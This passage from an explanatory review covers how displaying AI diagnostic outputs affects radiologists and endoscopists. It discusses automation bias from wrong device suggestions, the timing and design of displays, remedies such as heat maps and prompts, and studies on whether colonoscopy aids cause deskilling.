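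In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues report that 48% of the radiologists improved with the predictions. They cite a 2026 study by Martin in which people who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. That fits the model, since a reader who doesn't know how often they are wrong can't know when to defer to the prediction.

### Reading time and drafted reports

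The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, and the predictions slowed them by 4%, or about 7 seconds. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, gives a reason in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026): someone has to check whether each detection is real.

Where disease is rare, most of that work is spent on false alarms. The device in the earlier example raised 990 false alarms among 10,000 patients when 1% were ill. If a radiologist needs 20 seconds to dismiss each one, the device adds five and a half hours of work. To make up that time, the radiologist would have to read each of the 10,000 cases two seconds faster. The obvious way to do that is to search the unmarked parts of the image less carefully, which would weaken the human check that the hospital kept the clinician to provide.

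Software that drafts the report is more likely to save time, because writing takes up so much of the working day. Jeff Chang, co-founder of Rad AI, says reporting takes up 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. The company's product Impressions writes the summary at the end of a report from the findings the radiologist has dictated, and Imaging Technology News reports the vendor's claim that it saves an average of about an hour in a nine-hour shift. Drafts also made report-writing much faster in the Singapore study of chest X-rays, although the radiologists were reporting the same X-rays for a second time.

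These products make different errors likely. Impressions works from a reading the radiologist has already done, so a mistake such as the wrong side of the body will conflict with the dictated text. The Singapore tool drafted from the device's own findings, so the radiologist sees a conclusion during the first assessment. A radiologist can see and delete a false statement in such a draft, but will catch a missing finding only by searching the image as thoroughly as they would have without the draft, which reduces the time saved. A hospital that tries out drafting software should therefore measure missed findings as well as time saved.

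### Concurrent reading, second reading or no display

Concurrent reading works best when the output points to something the clinician may have overlooked and can check at once. Polyp detection is the clearest example, and fracture detection is probably similar. Concurrent reading is less suitable when the output is an opinion on the whole case, because the clinician has to judge how much of it is new.

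In second reading, the clinician at least has an independent assessment to compare with the output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists rated 112 mammography examinations alone. Four weeks later, they reassessed the examinations with the device's output and their earlier ratings in view, and changed 9.7% of their ratings. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, the trainees rated 72.0% as suspicious the first time and 82.3% the second. Some of the gain may have come from looking again, since no group reassessed the images without the device. The standard was again expert opinion, with no biopsy to confirm it.

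The trainees saw an output for every breast, whereas PRAIM's safety net interrupted radiologists only when the device rated a case highly suspicious and they did not. Some of the women whom radiologists recalled after these warnings had cancer. A hospital could likewise reserve second reading for cases where a confident output contradicts the clinician's judgment, which would add little time. Agarwal and colleagues had too few X-rays with confident high scores to confirm that such scores help readers. Neither PRAIM nor the study of trainees compared second reading with concurrent reading.

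The case for hiding the output is strongest for mid-range scores, which made the radiologists in the experiment less accurate. A hospital could ask the manufacturer whether the device can leave these scores blank. But clinicians would soon learn that a blank means the device is unsure, and they might react to that too, so the hospital would have to test the arrangement before relying on it.

Hiding the output is also reasonable where a trial has found no clear benefit. PROTEUS gives a busy stress echocardiography service little reason to show the report. A hospital that performs few of these scans has somewhat more reason to show it, but would be relying on a subgroup result that may be due to chance.

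## What happens when the output is wrong and the clinician can see it?

A device that helps clinicians on average will still sometimes be wrong, and a clinician who sees its output may follow it. They may act on a false flag, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the device marked a harmless shadow, or they may miss disease that the device left unmarked. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) calls these errors of commission and omission. Both are forms of automation bias, which the EU's AI Act names as a risk for people who oversee such systems.

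A false flag usually leads to another test, which exposes the mistake fairly soon, but a cancer that nobody marked may not be found for years. Hospitals will therefore hear much more about false flags than about omissions, even if the omissions do more harm.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues ran the best-known experiment, described in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do about breast findings. The radiologists saw each mammogram alongside a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

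*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the algorithm's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the 11 inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8% of the time, the 11 with moderate experience 24.8%, and the five most experienced 45.5%.

This comparison exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions because its baseline is correct suggestions rather than no suggestion. Part of the gap is therefore the help that correct suggestions gave. Also, a radiologist who picks the wrong category has not necessarily missed a cancer.

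*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readers with and without a real device, made by Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the device, and six weeks later read the same cases with its marks. The investigators deliberately included many of the device's mistakes: 14 cancers that it had missed and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked something.

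On the 14 cancers that the device had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the device. Familiarity with the images can't easily explain the drop, because it should have made the second reading, with the device, easier.

On the healthy cases with false marks, however, the readers did better with the device. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, whereas it would have fallen if they had obeyed every mark. The low scores on some marks may explain this. The device marked anything that scored at least 10 out of 100, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers found something to recall on it without the device, but only two did with it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand,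 2024), an earlier study of a Lunit device, counted an examination as positive only if it scored at least 40. A reader could reasonably take a 35 as a sign that the marked area was harmless.

When readers could see the output, they dropped some of their own suspicions, which was right in healthy women but wrong in women with cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists shared the double reading and the consensus discussions. With the device, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found.

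In the individual readings, radiologists switched from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive only six times. In 57 of the 168 switches to negative, the woman had cancer. The radiologists abandoned subtle findings, such as a distortion in the pattern of the breast tissue, more readily than calcifications, which are easier to see.

The device's threshold probably explains why its output led radiologists to recall fewer women. The manufacturer's device was set for ordinary screening, where few women have cancer and radiologists recall sparingly. On a list full of cancers, the radiologists had begun to recall much more freely, and the device's output made them more cautious. A lower threshold might have led them to recall even more women.

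Radiologists sometimes reject a device's reading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked mammograms that either a device or another radiologist had read first. When the first reading was wrong, their odds of reaching the correct answer were about twice as high if the device had made that reading than if a radiologist had. They also corrected more errors when they knew which of the two had read the mammogram first.

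Most of those corrections removed false alarms, some of which may have been easy to recognise. The radiologists rejected 63% of the device's false alarms over large benign calcifications, but only 21% of those over benign masses. Counting first readings by both people and the device, they removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). People who check marks made by a colleague or a device are better at deleting wrong ones than at finding what nobody marked.

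### False flags and follow-up

False marks can still mislead a clinician who lacks the experience to reject them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. They read 20 MRI scans with and without a device, and when they used it, they looked at its marks before the plain images. Half of the scans had at least one false mark.

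Three of the readers were residents with up to a year's experience of brain imaging. They called the falsely marked arteries certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the device, but in only seven with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine to 21. The three specialists in brain imaging called the same arteries certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the device.

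The residents also benefited most from the device. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. Suppose they read scans from 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have an aneurysm, and the device puts a false mark on 10% of the others. At the rates in the experiment, the residents would find six more aneurysms and send about 39 more healthy people for follow-up. A senior reader using the device would order few extra scans but also find few extra aneurysms.

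A wrong output can also affect treatment when the clinician has described the finding correctly. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast cases, each with a cancer risk supposedly estimated by AI. Each resident saw correct estimates for some cases and wrong ones for others, and chose a BI-RADS category and a next step for each case. Residents in their first three years recommended the right management in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Those in their last two years did about equally well with either (90.7% and 89.3%).

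In 19.4% of cases where the estimate was wrong but the residents had chosen the right category, they still followed the estimate when deciding on management. A resident might, for example, classify a lump as suspicious and then recommend follow-up imaging instead of a biopsy. Junior residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the correct ones, but often followed the wrong ones anyway.

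The 19.4% represents only about 18 decisions, and the residents read descriptions instead of images. The wrong estimates also affected more than management, since the juniors' choice of category fell from 57.3% correct to 38.7%. Even so, a hospital that checks for automation bias should look at clinicians' recommendations as well as the findings in their reports.

### Why clinicians follow a wrong output

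Following an output can be sensible even when the output turns out to be wrong. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance that a woman has cancer at 30%, and a device with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity marks nothing. If the radiologist and the device make independent errors, the chance falls to about 4.5%. The radiologist is right to become much less suspicious, but about one in 22 such women still has cancer. In an experiment that included only the women whose cancers the device missed, the device would appear to mislead the radiologist every time.

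Any experiment that selects cases the device got wrong will tend to make its output look harmful. These results can therefore be compatible with the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that radiologists, on average, gave an algorithm's prediction too little weight. Clinicians who follow the output are biased only if they trust it more than they should, given its accuracy and how often it makes the same errors they do.

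A clinician may also search less carefully once the device has marked the image. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that, on cancers the device had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the device and 0.47 without it. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the investigators attribute the missed cancers to this reduced search. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found alone. Readers probably looked at some of these cancers and decided they were harmless, as the radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did.

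Searching less can be useful when the marks are right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* describes another eye-tracking study, in which readers of 150 mammography examinations were more accurate with a device. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they spent more time on the areas it had marked and less on the rest of the breast. The same habit would make them more likely to miss a cancer in an unmarked area. Even without a device, people can miss large objects when they concentrate on something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts a well-known experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and about 83% failed to notice an inserted gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

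Anchoring is another proposed cause. People who see a figure before making a judgement tend to stay close to it, so a displayed risk of 10% may make a shadow look less worrying. Trust built up by earlier correct outputs may strengthen the effect. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues with five correct marks. Neither team compared this with a start that included mistakes, so their results can't show how much early trust matters. Many readers in the aneurysm study assumed the manufacturer had set the software to high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might miss.

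Time pressure is a plausible cause too, but none of these experiments varied it. Readers worked faster with the device in the aneurysm study (136 seconds per scan instead of 179) and in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues (13 seconds per examination instead of 21). They may have saved some of that time by searching unmarked areas less. If a hospital shortened reading slots after buying a device, readers would have to work at the faster pace.

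Fear of blame can lead a clinician to follow a flag without believing it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. More training in reading scans won't solve this. The hospital would need a rule that lets radiologists reject a flag, record why, and rely on the hospital's support if they turn out to be wrong.

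### How much of this would happen in a hospital?

Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, and that it doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The experiments show fairly consistently that wrong outputs can mislead clinicians, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

These studies differ from practice most in how often the device was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions after the first ten wrong, and 28 of the 60 cases in the study by Taib and colleagues contained a device error. If a screening programme examines 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and its device misses 15% of the cancers, then the device misses nine cancers, or about one in every 1,100 examinations. A reader in that programme would rarely face an unmarked cancer, but would get hardly any practice at spotting one, and would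 have to do so after hundreds of examinations in which an unmarked image really was normal.

The high share of cancers in these experiments could distort the results in either direction. Wolfe, a Harvard professor, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that radiologists tend to miss more disease as it becomes rarer. Omissions could therefore be more common in real screening. However, the radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues recalled a third of the healthy women when they worked alone. In ordinary screening they would have had far fewer suspicions to abandon because of the device's output.

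The experiments also had few readers. The finding that very experienced radiologists are better at resisting wrong suggestions rests on five people in Dratsch's study and three in the aneurysm study. No patient depended on the answers, so the readers may have taken less care than they would at work, although they had fewer interruptions. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues withheld earlier mammograms and medical histories, which would have given their radiologists independent reasons to disagree with the device. No comparable experiment has tested wrong suggestions during live ultrasound, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

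To decide whether to show the output, a hospital has to set the cancers lost through wrong outputs against those gained through correct ones. If s is the device's sensitivity, the overall effect on the reader is

change in sensitivity = s × gain on marked cancers − (1 − s) × loss on unmarked cancers

Suppose the loss is 32 percentage points, the fall that Taib and colleagues found. For a programme with 60 cancers among 10,000 women, the table shows how much readers would have to improve on the marked cancers to make up for that loss.

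| Device's sensitivity | Cancers it leaves unmarked | Cancers readers lose as a result | Gain needed on marked cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 21 | 6.7 | 17 points |
| 85% | 9 | 2.9 | 5.6 points |
| 95% | 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 points |

With a sensitivity of 85%, the device marks 51 cancers. If readers find 10 percentage points more of these than they would alone, they gain about five cancers and lose about three, for a net gain of two. If they find only 2 points more, they gain one and still lose three. The top row is close to the mix of cancers in the study by Taib and colleagues, where the device had marked 26 and missed 14, so their test set made the device look far more dangerous than a good one would be in practice.

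Radiologists who see a device's output can lose more detections than they gain. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the device missed 31% of the cancers at its threshold, and the radiologists lost 39 detections and gained 16. In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists found more cancers with a device than without one, so the gains there probably exceeded the losses, although both studies limited what radiologists saw and when.

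### Asking for a first assessment before showing the output

Letting clinicians decide before they see the output made little difference in a study by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and his colleagues, which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports. Six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations, and the investigators secretly moved 30% of the device's recommendations up or down by one category. Radiologists who saw the altered recommendation before deciding followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). Those who saw it after deciding switched to it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

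The difference is only four readings, so making a first assessment did little to protect the radiologists here. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), students and qualified radiographers also judged X-rays of the arm and hand before seeing the output of a model, which was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Seeing the output generally improved their accuracy, but not when the model was wrong.

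A device's output can also create risk by changing a clinician's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. Cîrlig and colleagues had trainees rate mammograms before seeing the device's output, then asked them why they had changed their assessments. When only their confidence had changed, the main reason was that they trusted the device more than their own first judgement. Someone who becomes surer of an answer without looking again is less likely to ask a colleague about it.

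A first assessment would protect patients better if the hospital restricted how radiologists could change it afterwards. PRAIM's safety net, for example, could prompt a radiologist to add a suspicion but never to drop one. A hospital could let a radiologist add a recall because of the output, but require a second radiologist to agree before anyone cancels one because of it. This would prevent many of the losses that Taib and colleagues found, but it would cause more false alarms. None of these experiments tested such a rule. Recording the first assessment would at least let the hospital count how often its radiologists change their minds, and in which direction.

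### Changing the threshold or hiding uncertain outputs

Taib and colleagues recommend setting the threshold to reduce the harm from missed cancers. According to AuntMinnie, they want manufacturers to prioritize avoiding misses, because readers may dismiss false marks, but not to increase the number of marks. These aims conflict for any one device, and only a more accurate device could achieve both.

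In the table, raising the device's sensitivity from 85% to 95% reduces the number of cancers that readers lose from about three to one. Suppose this also puts marks on the images of another 1,500 healthy women. Readers in the study took a median of 25 seconds on cases without marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. At nine extra seconds each, the additional marks would add just under four hours of reading per 10,000 women, which many programmes could manage. But readers might start to ignore the marks, and inexperienced ones might recall more healthy women. The device in this study already displayed marks for scores of 10 or higher, and 14 cancers in the test set still had no useful mark.

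The evidence for hiding uncertain outputs is indirect and comes mainly from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which mid-range scores did harm. But in the study by Taib and colleagues, low-scoring marks may have helped readers dismiss false alarms. Hiding outputs also can't prevent omissions, because when the device misses a cancer there is no mark to hide. It would leave more images unmarked, including some with a cancer that the device had given a low score.

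### Explaining the output

In the Milan experiment, the radiologists also read the examinations with heat maps, coloured overlays that show which parts of the image contributed most to the recommendation. With heat maps, they followed wrong recommendations about half as often as without them, in 17.8% of readings when they saw the recommendation first and 17.2% when they saw it second.

This is the largest effect of any remedy here, but it may be smaller in practice for two reasons. The radiologists used the heat maps in the last of three phases, at least a month apart, so they had already read the images twice. More importantly, the investigators had altered the recommendation, while the heat map presumably still came from the original model. A heat map highlighting a tumour beside a falsely low category would reveal the mistake. When a device makes a real mistake, its heat map will often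 be consistent with it, for example by highlighting the harmless shadow that the device misclassified as cancer, or by highlighting nothing.

Written explanations can help or harm depending on their form. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a study of language models by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in which radiologists did best when given step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors are used to such lists.

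### Training clinicians

Junior clinicians were the most easily misled in almost every experiment that compared levels of experience, so it makes sense to supervise them more closely when they use a device. But experienced clinicians can be misled too. The readers whose sensitivity fell by 32 points in the study by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years' experience.

Clinicians who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared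 with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had no errors. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

General warnings also seem to have little effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. A warning that applies equally to every case doesn't help a clinician decide which output to doubt. The Milan team proposes more specific training on the device's common failures and on cases where radiologists and the device disagreed, but it did not test this.

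### Prompting clinicians to check particular cases

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint. They randomised 72 physicians with training in AI to two groups. All the physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models, from different families.

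The physicians with the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial assigned the prompts at random, and the assessors didn't know who had received them, so this is good evidence that prompts can help. But the true benefit could be quite small, and the trial doesn't show how much of it came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure. The trial also tested a language model on written cases, half of which contained an error, not a device that reads images.

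A hospital could try something similar in imaging by running a second manufacturer's device and warning the radiologist when the two disagree. This would cost more and would help only where the devices make different mistakes. If both missed the same small cancer, the radiologist would see an unmarked image with no warning and might be even less inclined to look for the cancer.

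## Do clinicians lose skill when the algorithm works beside them?

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after regular work with an automated aid. Missing an unmarked cancer while the device is on is not enough to show deskilling, because the clinician might still find it with the device off. Deskilling matters when the clinician has to manage alone, for example because the device breaks down or rejects an image, and when somebody has to notice that the output is wrong.

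### Three claims that need different evidence

The most common claim is that experienced clinicians lose skills. To test it, researchers need each clinician's unaided results from before the device arrives and after months of use. They also need results from similar clinicians who never had the device, because patients and equipment change over the same months.

Trainees who learn with a device may never acquire the skill in the first place. Before-and-after results can't test this, because beginners have little skill to lose and improve with practice anyway. Researchers would have to randomise trainees to learn with or without the device and then test all of them without it.

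Another possibility is that clinicians pay less attention on days when the device is off because they are used to having a back-up. In that case they would have lost no skill, and their results should recover soon after the hospital removes the device for good. Researchers could detect this by comparing device-free days at hospitals that switch the device on and off with ordinary days at hospitals that have never had one.

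### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covers four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced a polyp-detection device between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial in which the device switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

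Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the device arrived with unaided ones from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the device arrived, when the doctors were still getting used to it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

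| | Unaided, before | Unaided, after | Aided, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The number of advanced adenomas detected, the type most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. If they did start to miss more growths, they mostly missed the less dangerous ones.

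The result also suggests that the benefit found in trials of these devices may be exaggerated. In many of them, the doctors who performed the unaided colonoscopies may have used the device on other patients, which could have lowered their unaided detection. In the Polish data, detection was 2.9 percentage points higher with the device than without it during the same months, but still 3.1 points lower than before the device was introduced. The Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this argument is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the control-group doctors had used a device.

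### Other explanations for the fall

The low rate in aided procedures is also a reason to doubt that deskilling explains the fall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such devices raised detection by 8.1 points. A gain of that size would have brought the aided rate to about 30%, even if the doctors had become worse at working unaided. If patients had fewer adenomas, for example, detection would have fallen with or without the device, which would explain why both rates were low. However, the difference between the aided rate and the earlier unaided rate was small enough to be chance, and the device may have worked less well at these centres.

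The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the result. But the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. Patients from the waiting list could also have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

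The doctors may also have been busier. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that fatigue or shorter appointments could have reduced detection. Budzyń and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. However, each centre contributed between 197 and 201 colonoscopies to the first period, which would be an odd coincidence if the study included every eligible patient. If the centres instead selected about 200 each, the workload may have risen less than it appears, and it would matter how they chose them.

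Season is another possible cause of the fall in detection, because the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. Without figures from an earlier winter, or from centres that had no device, nobody can tell whether it would have happened anyway.

A few endoscopists account for much of the fall. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the centre with the highest initial rate is excluded, the overall fall is 4.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to be closer to the average when measured again. This may explain why rates fell most at the best centres, but it doesn't by itself explain why the average fell.

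It would also be surprising for such experienced doctors to lose a skill so quickly, since they averaged only about 39 aided colonoscopies each in the second period, not counting the excluded ones. Osmani suggests that they may have changed their habits instead, which would fit the idea that they paid less attention on device-free days. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on a device to spot polyps practise spotting less and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reasonably described the study as "hypothesis-generating".

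### The Japanese study and the letters about it

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. They studied colonoscopies done from January 2021 to December 2023 at one centre in Japan, where half of the endoscopy rooms had a detection device. They used statistical matching to compare 2,356 aided procedures with 2,356 unaided ones on similar patients. Fifty-three endoscopists did the procedures, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

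The study tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total of results measured against a target. In a simple version with a target of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total, and each one without an adenoma subtracts 0.25. The total stays roughly level while the doctor meets the target and falls if detection drops below it. If a doctor were losing skill, the plotted total for unaided procedures would worsen.

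By contrast, Okumura and colleagues found that endoscopists who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the device arrived got better over time at unaided colonoscopy. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, overstates the result when it calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. As the editorial points out, the study took place at one centre and excluded beginners, and the team included developers of the device. The study had no group of endoscopists who never used the device. Three years of practice might have improved the doctors' skills anyway, which could hide a loss caused by the device. The editorial also says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but every endoscopist in that study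 was experienced.

In February 2026, the journal printed a critical letter by Henry and East, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Henry and East noted that endoscopists in the Japanese study had found more high-grade adenomas and invasive cancers without the device than with it. They suggested that the device might distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

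The percentages in the exchange make this difference look larger than it probably was. *Reply to Henry and East* (Okumura et al., 2026) reports that high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% without the device and 3.0% with it, and invasive cancers 1.8% and 0.7%. These can't all be shares of patients, because the reported counts don't match the size of the groups. They are probably shares of all the growths found, and the aided endoscopists seem to have found more growths in total, which would lower their percentages. The number of high-grade adenomas was almost the same, at 79 without the device and 72 with it, while the number of cancers was 31 without it and 16 with it.

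The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. But the cancers averaged 20.6 mm in diameter, and a distracting mark would seldom make a doctor overlook one that large. More likely, as Okumura's team argues, the unaided rooms happened to receive more patients with cancer. If so, the matching did not make the groups fully alike. A gradual change in which patients went to which room could produce a trend over time, though a constant difference between the groups could not.

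### How both results could be right

The Polish study measured a change over a few months, and the Japanese study measured a trend over three years. Both results would be correct if doctors paid less attention at first on device-free days and later adjusted, if the Polish fall came from the change in patients, or if doctors in Japan lost some skill but gained more from three years of practice.

The amount of unaided practice doesn't explain the difference, because endoscopists in both studies continued to do about half of their colonoscopies unaided.

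A newer trial from Norway supports the idea that any effect is temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without a device, then with one, and then without it again. The trial counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

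| Endoscopists | Before the device | With the device | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the device was removed than before it arrived. Pedersen and colleagues think the fall in Poland may have been temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using the device on other days.

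The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. The device also didn't help this group find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The same doctors might lose more skill with a device that did help them.

### Trainees, radiology and pathology

The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps with the device, but the trial does not show that they learned from it. Their detection rate after the device was removed looks higher than at the start mainly because three endoscopists with low rates did the fewest colonoscopies in the last phase, between 14 and 25 each. Once the analysis adjusted for differences between endoscopists, the improvement almost disappeared.

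They had about 17 more months of experience by then, and no group trained without a device, so it is unclear whether they should have improved more. Each had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the result provides little evidence about people who learn with a device from their first day.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, come closer to testing that. They retrospectively compared the independent work of six Polish endoscopists, some trained with a device and others conventionally, and concluded that training with a device led to better colonoscopies later. The result is encouraging, but with only six people, a difference in talent or teaching could explain it.

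There is much less evidence from other specialties. Sánchez searched four databases for studies of doctors in any specialty, most recently in August 2026. Of the nine studies that support the review's main findings, only the Polish one examined lost unaided skill, and none measured how radiologists or pathologists read unaided after months of working with a device. Researchers have started to study training in radiology. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), for example, is about AI-supported training for residents. For now, claims that radiologists or pathologists lose skill are mostly extrapolated from colonoscopy. The extrapolation may not hold, because an endoscopist has to steer a camera and search a moving picture, while a radiologist can go back to the same image.

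### How the position changes unaided practice

A hospital determines how much unaided practice its clinicians get when it chooses where to put the device.

| Position | Unaided practice left | When the device fails |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Every case, although the reader may know which ones the device flagged | Staff read in order of arrival or by the referrer's urgency label |
| Second reading | A full first assessment of every case | Clinicians lose a check, or need another human reader if the device had replaced one |
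| Concurrent reading | None, unless the hospital schedules it | Clinicians read alone, perhaps for the first time in months |
| Rule-out | Only the cases that the device passes on, if it shows no marks | Somebody has to read all the other cases too |
| Autonomous reading | None | The service may have nobody able to read |

Of the positions in which clinicians see the device's findings, second reading gives them the most practice at reading unaided, and patients still benefit from the output. However, it may take longer. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on lung nodules in CT scans, second reading added an average of 78 seconds per case and concurrent reading saved 11, though either difference could be due to chance. Second reading also preserves practice only if clinicians take the first assessment seriously, and they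 may search carelessly if they expect a correction a minute later.

Rule-out changes the kind of practice clinicians get as well as the amount. In the earlier rule-out example, the device passes 1,080 of the 10,000 cases to the clinician, including 90 ill patients. The clinician finds disease in one case in 12 instead of one in 100. This is good practice at recognising disease but not at recognising the many harmless variations in healthy people. If the device fails, the clinician returns to a list that is almost entirely normal and may recall too many patients.

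### What a hospital can do

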